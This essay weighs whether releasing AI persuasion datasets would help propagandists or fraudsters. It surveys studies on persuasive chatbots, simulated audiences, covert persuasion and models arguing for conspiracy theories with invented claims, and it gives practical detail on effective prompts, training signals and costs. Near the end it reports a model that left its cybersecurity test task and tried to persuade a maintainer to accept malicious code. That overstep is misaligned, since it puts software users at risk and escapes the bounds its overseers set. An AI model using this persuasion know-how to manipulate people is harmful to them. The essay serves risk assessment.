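Neither team measured whether the trained models changed anybody's mind. Cheng and You had 45 people read 149 transcripts and judge whether the AI listener had changed its view in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. Han and colleagues had experts read 100 conversations and guess the listener's final opinion, and the experts were right 78% of the time. These checks show that the listener's stated opinion fits the conversation, but a reader can see that the listener has changed its view and still find the argument unconvincing.

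An AI listener may also not hold an opinion that anyone can change. In *ToMAP*, the listener disagrees at the start because it is prompted to. A persuader may therefore score well by getting the model to abandon an assigned role, which is different from changing a person's long-held belief.

Newer work tries to draw more information from the simulated listener. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that estimates the listener's belief after every turn from the listener's internal probabilities and rewards the persuader for changing that belief. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026), the persuader chooses among 27 strategies at each turn, optionally using a running estimate of the listener's personality. These methods can make training more efficient, but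 the persuader still learns from simulated reactions.

These experiments made little use of what sets a persuasion dataset apart from a list of topics. Cheng and You mainly took the claims from their four corpora and used an AI listener in place of the record of how people had reacted. Withholding ratings would therefore hardly have hindered either project. Human ratings could still help someone who trains a model this way, because they show which AI listener reacts most like a person. A few thousand ratings might be enough, since choosing among a handful of listeners takes much less data than training a reward model.

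## Whether the same signal is available elsewhere

Someone who can't get a persuasion dataset can still write a better prompt, use a stronger model, learn from likes and clicks, have an AI system judge arguments, or pay people to react to them. Releasing a dataset helps a persuader only as much as it improves on the best of these options. It probably adds very little for someone who can use a leading commercial model, since these models already persuade people better than champion debaters do. The dataset is more useful to someone who must rely on a small open model and can't observe whether their audience changes its mind.

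### Prompts

In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved participants by 8.34 points, while one to present plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.60, or 27% more. Four others told the model to tell stories, to point out that other people agreed with the position, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing). Another used methods from debates in the British Parliament, and the last described all the strategies and let the model choose. None of these six moved participants more than 1.37 points further than the basic instruction did, and moral appeals and deep canvassing were significantly less persuasive than the basic instruction.

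The valuable part of this result is the ranking of strategies. Without it, a persuader might have chosen deep canvassing, which had worked well for human campaigners, and done worse than with no strategy at all. Withholding the exact wording of the prompts would protect very little, because anyone who has read the paper's main conclusion can tell a model to argue with facts and evidence. The team could have kept the ranking secret only by not publishing the finding. A fuller prompt didn't help either, since the one that described every strategy was at least 0.9 points less persuasive than the one that asked for facts.

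A long, tuned prompt is different if its wording contains information that a summary leaves out. A team might test hundreds of versions on real participants and keep the one that works best without knowing why. The prompt might include tested answers to the most common objections on one issue. It might also include successful conversations for the model to imitate, which would make it a small persuasion dataset. Some wordings also get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. In these cases a team could publish the general strategy and its measured effect but withhold the text. The team might not have to withhold it for long, because a prompt tuned to one model may work less well on the next.

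Asking for facts reduced accuracy. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. This drop would matter far less to a propagandist than to a health service.

### Unmodified models

Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, without any persuasion training, in their 2026 contest between AI systems and human persuaders. In the attitude experiments, the models received the facts-and-evidence instruction and argued for positions on ten British policy issues. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

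| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Their attitude change | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

*Attitude change in percentage points, compared with a control group. Pay excludes bonuses.*

The humans had a fair chance to prepare. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people across the experiments with survey workers, tournament winners and debaters, and no estimate exceeded the AI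 average.

In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the model to explain what an individual donation achieves, which is another instruction that fits in one sentence. All these conversations took place in typed text, which suits a model better than a canvasser who normally talks to people in person, so the results don't show that AI would raise more than canvassers do face to face.

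Extra training adds little for someone who can already use these models. The unmodified AI systems moved attitudes by about 13 points, while the reward model in the earlier British study added an average of 0.63 points to commercial models, about a twentieth as much. The two studies used different issues and mostly different models, however. In the earlier study, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personal information and training moved attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The later models came fairly close to 15.9 points with a single sentence of advice.

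Some evidence points the other way. The texts that Dalmiere and colleagues got from GPT-4 persuaded readers no better than neutral ones, although that result is hard to trust and involved short essays, not conversations. A more serious limitation is that the 2026 contest covered ordinary policy positions and a well-known charity, which commercial models will readily argue for. Someone who wants to promote a fraud or a conspiracy theory may be refused or lose their account, and have to use open models, which nobody tested against the debaters.

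### Likes and clicks

Social media companies can see how people respond to different wordings of the same message. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, turned such responses into training data. They gathered 180 million tweets from company accounts and paired tweets that the same account had posted within 45 days of each other, with similar content but very different numbers of likes. This gave them 1.57 million pairs, about 28 times the number of conversations used to train the British reward model, though a single tweet can appear in up to 20 pairs.

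Most models that had not been trained on the tweets were close to chance at picking which of two tweets got more likes. GPT-4o did best of these, at about 57%, or up to 62% when it was given some examples first. A much smaller model trained on the tweets was right 77% to 81% of the time. Likes evidently follow patterns that a model can learn from the tweets but hadn't learned from its other training. Marketing experts may not know these patterns either. Singh and colleagues examined more than 1,000 advertisements from a large company and found no significant correlation between how much its marketers had spent on each one and how well it performed.

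The team also had the trained model rewrite unpopular tweets, but a second model trained on the same likes scored the results. High scores therefore show that the rewrites resemble popular tweets, not that they would persuade anybody. The skill may be more general, since Singh and colleagues report that their model did at least as well as GPT-4 at predicting how readers had reacted to the arguments in Anthropic's dataset. However, GPT-4 did poorly on the tweets, so this isn't a demanding comparison.

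Meta has tested a similar idea on the public, using click rates to train a model that suggests new versions of advertisers' text (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same picture and target audience, so the researchers could compare the wordings directly. They turned these comparisons into about 7 million preference pairs, trained a reward model on them, and used it for reinforcement learning.

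In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, the new model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% with a model that imitated selected advertisements to 3.3%. The true increase could be anywhere from 0.7% to 13%. This is another case in which learning from measured results worked better than copying good examples.

The reward model behind this gain was right about only 57% of new pairs, probably in part because the labels were noisy. Each text had at least 2,000 views, but at a click rate of 3.1%, 2,000 views produce only about 62 clicks. With that many views, a text whose true click rate was 6.7% higher than the other's would come out ahead only about 65% of the time. A single reader per argument gives almost the same accuracy under the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's data. Meta can make up for this noise with millions of pairs, which hardly anyone else can do.

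Whether likes and clicks measure persuasion depends on what the persuader wants. Most people who like a company's tweet probably liked the company already, and the number of likes depends on how many people the platform showed the tweet to. A click is closer to a real decision but may only reflect curiosity. Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Neither measure shows whether anyone changed their mind about an issue such as immigration or vaccines.

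*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which talking with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But there was no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. If that holds more widely, ratings of agreement are a poor guide to getting signatures or money, just as clicks are a poor guide to changing opinions. A seller would probably find Meta's data more useful than all the persuasion datasets that academics have published.

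Meta can use its pairs at any time, but outsiders depend on what others release or collect. Singh and colleagues collected their data through Twitter's programming interface, which closed in January 2023, so another team could not simply repeat the collection. They describe their benchmark as open, however, so this substitute for a public persuasion dataset is itself partly public.

### AI judges and simulated audiences

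A persuader with no platform can ask a language model which argument would work better. When Anthropic tried this in 2024, the models' scores did not match people's well, and newer models still predict one person's reaction poorly. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), eight models played the author of a Change My View post and decided whether a reply had changed their mind. Half of the 6,032 replies had earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view, from the real author. The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the best, GPT-5.5, agreed only slightly with people (0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

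Part of the gap arises because one person's decision to award a delta is partly unpredictable. But the models also made systematic mistakes. People were more likely to award a delta to a reply that introduced something new, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, such as expertise. Some models accepted almost everything and others accepted very little. They still agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so a persuader can't remove the errors by averaging many AI judges, although this could work with many human judges.

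Models seem much better at predicting averages. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which matched or beat human forecasters. According to a later version of the paper, which covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so it can't have memorized all the answers.

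These results are compatible because it is easier to predict how thousands of people will react on average than how one Reddit user will. The experiments also differed in topic and method, so GPT-4 could do well by recognising which kinds of treatment have large effects. A persuader usually has the harder task of ranking several similar arguments for the same position. A high correlation across 70 experiments doesn't show that a model can do this.

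*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides the best evidence that simulated audiences can be used to train a more persuasive model. El and Zou trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, played an audience of 20 invented characters, who explained their reactions and chose between two messages. The training used no human ratings. El and Zou then showed people pairs of product descriptions by one of the models, one written before training and the other after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), compared with about 55.9% for the simulated customers.

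That is a very close match, and El and Zou measured people's own choices, which the human check in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* did not. But they checked only one model on one task, and choosing between two descriptions of an electronic gadget is much easier than giving up a political belief.

Training also made harmful content more common in most of El and Zou's tests, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. For the model that people later judged, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. For the other model, the share of social media posts with false information rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. These shares are still small, but an honest company would have to check for such content.

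A small commercial model can simulate an audience very cheaply. One round with 20 characters and 1,024 products takes about 20,000 judgements, which would cost about £20,000 from people at £1 per judgement. The simulated audience also doesn't need to be very accurate, as Meta's reward model shows. As with other AI listeners, the main danger is that the model being trained learns tricks that work only on the simulated audience, but a modest set of human ratings would reveal this.

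### Paying for new data

The surest substitute is to collect the data again. The earlier estimate of £113,000 for the British reward model's training data assumed pay of £12 an hour, which is also about what participants in the 2026 contest earned. But it allowed only ten minutes per conversation, and the talking alone took nine. If the questions before and after took another six minutes, each conversation would take 15 minutes and cost £3 in pay. If the recruitment company adds a third, which is a guess, the total is £4 per conversation.

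| Conversations | Participants' pay | With recruitment fee | Likely gain for a small open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | £12,000 | £16,000 | 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | 1.0 point |
| 56,283 (reward model's training data) | £169,000 | £225,000 | 2.3 points |
| 91,000 (whole British study) | £273,000 | £364,000 | – |

The gains in the last column start from the 2.32 points that the British reward model added and assume, as before, that a reward model's accuracy grows with the square root of the number of rated conversations. These rough estimates suggest that a persuader could get almost half the benefit for less than a fifth of the price. The last row has no estimate because the whole study includes conversations used to test the trained models.

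These figures leave out staff and software, which could easily double the cost for a new team. A persuader could save money because they don't need a control group, fact-checking or a follow-up survey. Generating the AI's side of the conversations would add only about £2,800 for the full training set, even at 5 pence per conversation.

Finding enough people could be a bigger problem than paying them. Denison (2026), in *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments*, describes a project for which the recruitment company Prolific supplied more than 76,000 British participants for 91,000 conversations in nine weeks. Denison doesn't name the client, but the figures match the British study. (Its paper gives dates from December 2024 to May 2025, so the nine weeks probably count only active recruitment.) Prolific had to admit people from its waiting list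 to meet demand, and its staff adjusted recruitment during the project. The article advertises Prolific's services, but it does suggest that a project of this size attracts attention, so a propaganda group would need a convincing cover story to run one.

Some persuaders can avoid both the cost and the cover story. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. A campaign that does this has its own conversation logs. If it asks people at the start and end of each conversation how they plan to vote, it also has ratings from the people it wants to persuade.

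### Who gains most from public data

Public data seems most useful to persuaders without users, money or a platform. The table compares several kinds of persuader to test this, assuming that a team has released a dataset as large as the British conversation logs.

| Persuader | What they already have | What the data would add |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising or social media company | Clicks, likes and often purchases from millions of people | Records of changed opinions, which it could afford to collect |
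| AI company | Conversation logs, money and skilled staff | Very little |
| State or national campaign | Money and an audience | Some weeks saved, and no need for a cover story |
| Fraud group | Records of which victims paid | Little, because payment is what it wants to predict |
| Small political influence operation | Fake accounts or a list of phone numbers, and likes and replies | A measure of changed opinions that it can't easily get |
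| Individual without an audience | A chatbot | A more persuasive model, but nobody to use it on |

The claim is right about money, since saving £225,000 matters little to Meta or a government but a great deal to a group of five people. It is less clearly right about access to users and platforms, which provide both feedback and an audience. Someone without that access learns the most from the dataset but has the least opportunity to use it. A fraud group has an audience, but it also knows who sent money, which is better feedback than any attitude study could provide.

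That leaves the small political operation with the most to gain. It can reach people, but likes and replies don't show whether they changed their minds. Commercial models may refuse its requests, so it has more reason to use an open model, and the British reward model helped open models most. The operation would still need someone who can train a reward model, and it has other ways to improve. In the British study, the larger Llama model was 1.7 points more persuasive than the smaller one without any persuasion data, which is most of the 2.3 points that the reward model added on average. A newer open model might add as much again for free. Nobody has measured how much a reward model would add to a newer open model, and if it added only half a point, the British logs would be of little use to the operation.

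University groups and watchdog organisations usually have no users, little money and no platform, which is true of fewer persuaders. They can use the data without an audience, but they have fewer alternatives to it. A persuader can manage with likes or an AI judge that is right 59% of the time, because a rough signal still improves the average message. Checking a published finding about people requires the responses of the people in that study, for which there is no substitute.

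## Whether persuasion in studies means harm outside them

A persuasion dataset does harm only if someone uses it to persuade people in ordinary life. Nearly all measurements of AI persuasion so far come from people who had agreed to read an argument or talk with an AI, usually for money. Outside a study, people can ignore a message or close the window. If persuasion mostly fails under those conditions, making AI more persuasive through training matters less, and the case for open release is stronger.

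### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

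The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert chatbot's effect was 1 percentage point and the open conversation's was 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

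The covert effect may be zero, but it could also be as high as 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the open conversation's effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin.

A small average effect could mean that the covert arguments didn't work, or that people rarely heard them. Suppose the policy came up for only one participant in ten, and the chatbot moved those people as far as the open conversation moved its participants. The average effect would then be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. A public table showing how often the topic arose for each participant would help distinguish these explanations without revealing any conversations.

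Some evidence favours the second explanation. In one version of the DebunkBot experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the AI relevant facts to present but no explicit goal of persuading anyone. Belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version. So an AI doesn't have to argue openly to change minds, at least when the person is already discussing the subject. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found evidence that models can persuade people who engage with them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, seven models tested on 19,145 people were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

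Timing may explain part of the gap, if participants answered the final questions soon after the open conversation. In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. At that rate, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 would shrink to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

Kalla's experiment covers one policy and a chatbot that waited for an opportunity to persuade, whereas a paid campaign starts the conversation itself. A fraudster can succeed by deceiving a few people, without shifting the average. People who use companion apps may talk to them about their lives every day, and may trust them more than a chatbot they use for work. The experiment also doesn't show what training on persuasion data would add.

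For covert political persuasion through a general chatbot, though, the result weakens the case for withholding data. The largest gain from training in the British study was about 50%, which would raise the covert effect from 1 point to 1.5 if it carried over. Even one point would mean a million people for a chatbot with 100 million users. But only a company that runs such a chatbot could persuade people on that scale, and it would have plenty of its own conversation logs.

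### Attention and reach

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a broader version of Kalla's argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Simon accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. A persuader first has to get someone's attention and then shift a view the person already holds. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will continue to see little political news, however much of it AI produces.

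AI makes arguments almost free to produce, but a campaign still has to pay to reach voters, which limits how much it can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Such comparisons rest partly on guesswork. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), the team asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's 16-point survey effect would remain in a real campaign, one day after people saw it as an unskippable YouTube ad.

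Persuasive skill still matters when attention is expensive. If a model became 50% more persuasive and the cost of reaching people stayed the same, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third, to between $32 and $50. The high cost of attention limits how many people a campaign can talk to, but it also gives the campaign more reason to make each conversation more persuasive.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for real-world effects and finds hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of this spending but lost heavily, and Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some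 got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An AI-generated video is an advertisement, and its failure is little evidence about conversations, which persuade people much more in experiments. Election results have so many causes that a small effect of AI would be undetectable. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and its first report dates from 2024, when models were less persuasive. Tadepalli shows that AI has not had a huge, obvious effect on politics, but an effect of half a point could easily go unnoticed.

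Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative, because they come from real conversations with voters who never joined a study. In one campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the AI, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, 1,700 would reply and between 170 and 340 would stay. If those who stayed shifted as much as people did in Kalla's open conversation, the campaign would gain between 36 and 71 supporters. A model that was 50% more persuasive would add another 18 to 36, while doubling the reply rate would add 36 to 71.

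Most persuasion datasets can't help anyone double the reply rate to their messages. Researchers pay participants to stay until the end, so the data shows what changes the minds of people who are already listening. Records of clicks and replies are better for learning what gets people to start listening. Campaigns already collect them, since the systems described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about.

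One reply to the sceptics is that people often come to the AI themselves. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that political campaigns are learning to influence what voters' own chatbots say about candidates. The campaign doesn't have to interrupt voters, because they ask the questions. But it doesn't train or run the chatbot, so it would gain more from knowing which websites the chatbot relies on than from a collection of rated arguments.

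Companion apps are a stronger example, because their users give them attention regularly. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, Anna Gausen described long-running studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. They became most attached to systems that made moderate efforts to form a relationship. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. These conversations changed whom they preferred to turn to for support, even when they had not chosen to talk to an AI.

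These studies are about attachment, and an attached user is not necessarily easier to persuade about politics or money. But a developer could learn from the studies' conversation logs how to keep people coming back, which they couldn't learn from ordinary persuasion datasets. A team that has months of companion conversations, with records of who became attached, should therefore be more careful with them than with the same number of ten-minute political debates. The companion conversations are also likely to be far more private.

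Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that studies can also understate what AI can do, because researchers must follow ethical rules. By Linch's figures, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of humans in OpenAI's Change My View test, while the University of Zurich team's covert accounts, using invented identities, reached about the 98th on the real forum. Linch considers the Zurich experiment more realistic in one respect, since illegitimate persuaders will lie too. However, the two figures come from different measures, and users of Change My View have asked to hear opposing arguments. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional persuader.

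The sceptics seem to be right about mass political messaging today, but their argument is much weaker when people seek out the conversation or a persuader needs only a few successes.

### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

Once an AI has someone's attention, it can make their beliefs less accurate as well as more accurate. Costello and colleagues showed this in four experiments on conspiracy theories for people who were unsure about a theory, rating its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the one on accuracy.

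| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

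*Change in belief, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.*

On average, the false side was about as persuasive as the true one, but the distributions differed. In the first experiment, arguing against the theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved 7% that far.

Gemini made the most false claims but raised belief less than Claude or Grok did, so more false claims did not mean more persuasion. A model can also mislead people with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues found that arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations where its claims were most accurate.

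The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for the false side by about 60% and left the effect of arguing for the true side almost unchanged. In 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory but had only 64% of its usual effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduced effect largely to the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, but by a rough calculation from their figures, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the reduction.

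This protection disappears when someone else trains and runs the model, because whoever runs it can leave the instruction out. GPT-5.2's resistance to promoting conspiracy theories is more robust, but it protects people only from persuaders who use GPT-5.2. The resistance mostly held even when the researchers allowed the model to lie, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

Publishing only accurate arguments would keep ready-made falsehoods out of a dataset, but a model trained on it could still learn to persuade by making many specific claims, which seems to work whether or not the claims are true. Conversations in which an AI debunks conspiracy theories are therefore not automatically safe to release, though they would add little for a persuader who can use Claude, Grok or Gemini.

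Correcting false claims afterwards is another protection, and it depends less on who runs the model. After the first experiment, a second AI corrected the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But that AI had the full transcript and spoke to participants within minutes. In ordinary life, others may not know what a propagandist's chatbot told someone.

People also seem reluctant to spread beliefs that the AI has persuaded them to adopt. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of these increases was clearly different from zero. If people behave the same way on real platforms,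 measured changes in private belief overstate how far a false claim would spread.

### Skill, volume and false identities

Reports of AI-assisted influence outside studies are now fairly common. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) lists three kinds of influence reported in the past year. The institute warns that these reports don't show how effective the influence is or why it works. The three kinds depend on different abilities, only some of which a persuasion dataset could improve. The second and third columns of the table below are inferences from the institute's short descriptions.

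| Reported use | What AI mainly provides | What a persuasion dataset would add |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked workers get IT jobs at Western companies under false identities | A believable identity | Little, since employers look mainly at skills and documents |
| Extremist groups expand their recruitment | Volume, and possibly persuasive conversations | Possibly a lot, if recruiters talk with people at length |
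| Influence operations produce content in many languages | Speed and translation | Little, unless people read the content |

AI-written messages can do harm in large numbers even if each one is weak. *Can AI persuade us?*, a post on the University of Bath's IPR blog, notes that large amounts of AI-written content make coordinated campaigns harder to identify. But any capable language model can produce that much content, so withholding human ratings would not reduce it. Withholding them would not reduce the use of false identities either, since the Zurich accounts invented theirs without being trained to.

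Extremist recruitment should be the main worry for a team with conversation logs. A method that works on only one person in a thousand could still be valuable to an extremist group, which doesn't need to move average opinion. The group also has to keep hesitant people talking and answer their doubts, and long conversation logs with measured outcomes could teach a model to do both.

The institute also reports that, during one of its own cybersecurity tests in the summer, a model went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. That one person's decision could have affected everyone who used the software. Average attitude change across thousands of people is a poor guide to this kind of risk, and so is the failure of AI advertisements in an election.

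### Political arguments, donation appeals and fraud scripts

Real-world evidence is most reassuring about political arguments. A campaign has to reach large numbers of people who may not want to listen, and more than half of the effect may disappear within a month. A small dataset of policy arguments does little to solve either problem. Large conversation logs could make each conversation more effective, but the number of voters who reply would still limit the gain.

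Political prompts also have defensive uses. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the most persuasive prompt from the British study to test warnings on participants in the UK. One group saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, following the approach of the European Union's AI Act. Another also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. A simpler warning had made no detectable difference in the DebunkBot experiments, so the wording or the subject may matter. Other teams can investigate this more easily if they can use the same prompt. Disclosing the intent to persuade would help only with chatbots whose operators obey the law.

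Donation appeals need more caution because someone who gives money during a conversation has already given it, even if they change their mind the next day. AI raised far more for charity than canvassers did in the British contest, but Linch objects that participants were giving away fractions of a pound, which may not predict how they would respond to requests for larger gifts. A household that readily gives 50 pence might think for a week before giving £500. Still, a fake charity would learn more from payment records than from agreement ratings. A team could publish the amounts and the analysis code but withhold a large collection of transcripts.

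The sceptical evidence hardly applies to fraud. Tadepalli deliberately considers only politics and social media, and Simon lists scams among the possible dangers. The reply rate that disappointed a political campaign could be profitable for a fraudster. If 1.7% of 100,000 people reply to a fraudulent message, and one in a hundred of those sends £2,000, the fraudster takes £34,000 from 17 people. A survey of average attitudes would not detect this.

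Researchers can't ethically defraud people to find out whether persuasion causes harm outside studies, so they use milder substitutes. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied 233 people making financial choices, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. Much less is at stake in an experiment than when people could lose their savings, and most people are probably more careful with their savings. But a fraudster can approach thousands of people and can succeed even if only a few of them are careless.

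A collection of fraud scripts with records of who paid would therefore be the most dangerous of the three kinds to publish, even if it were small. It would also have fewer honest uses than a set of political arguments. Banks and telephone companies could use the scripts to recognise scams, and a team could give those companies access without publishing the scripts.
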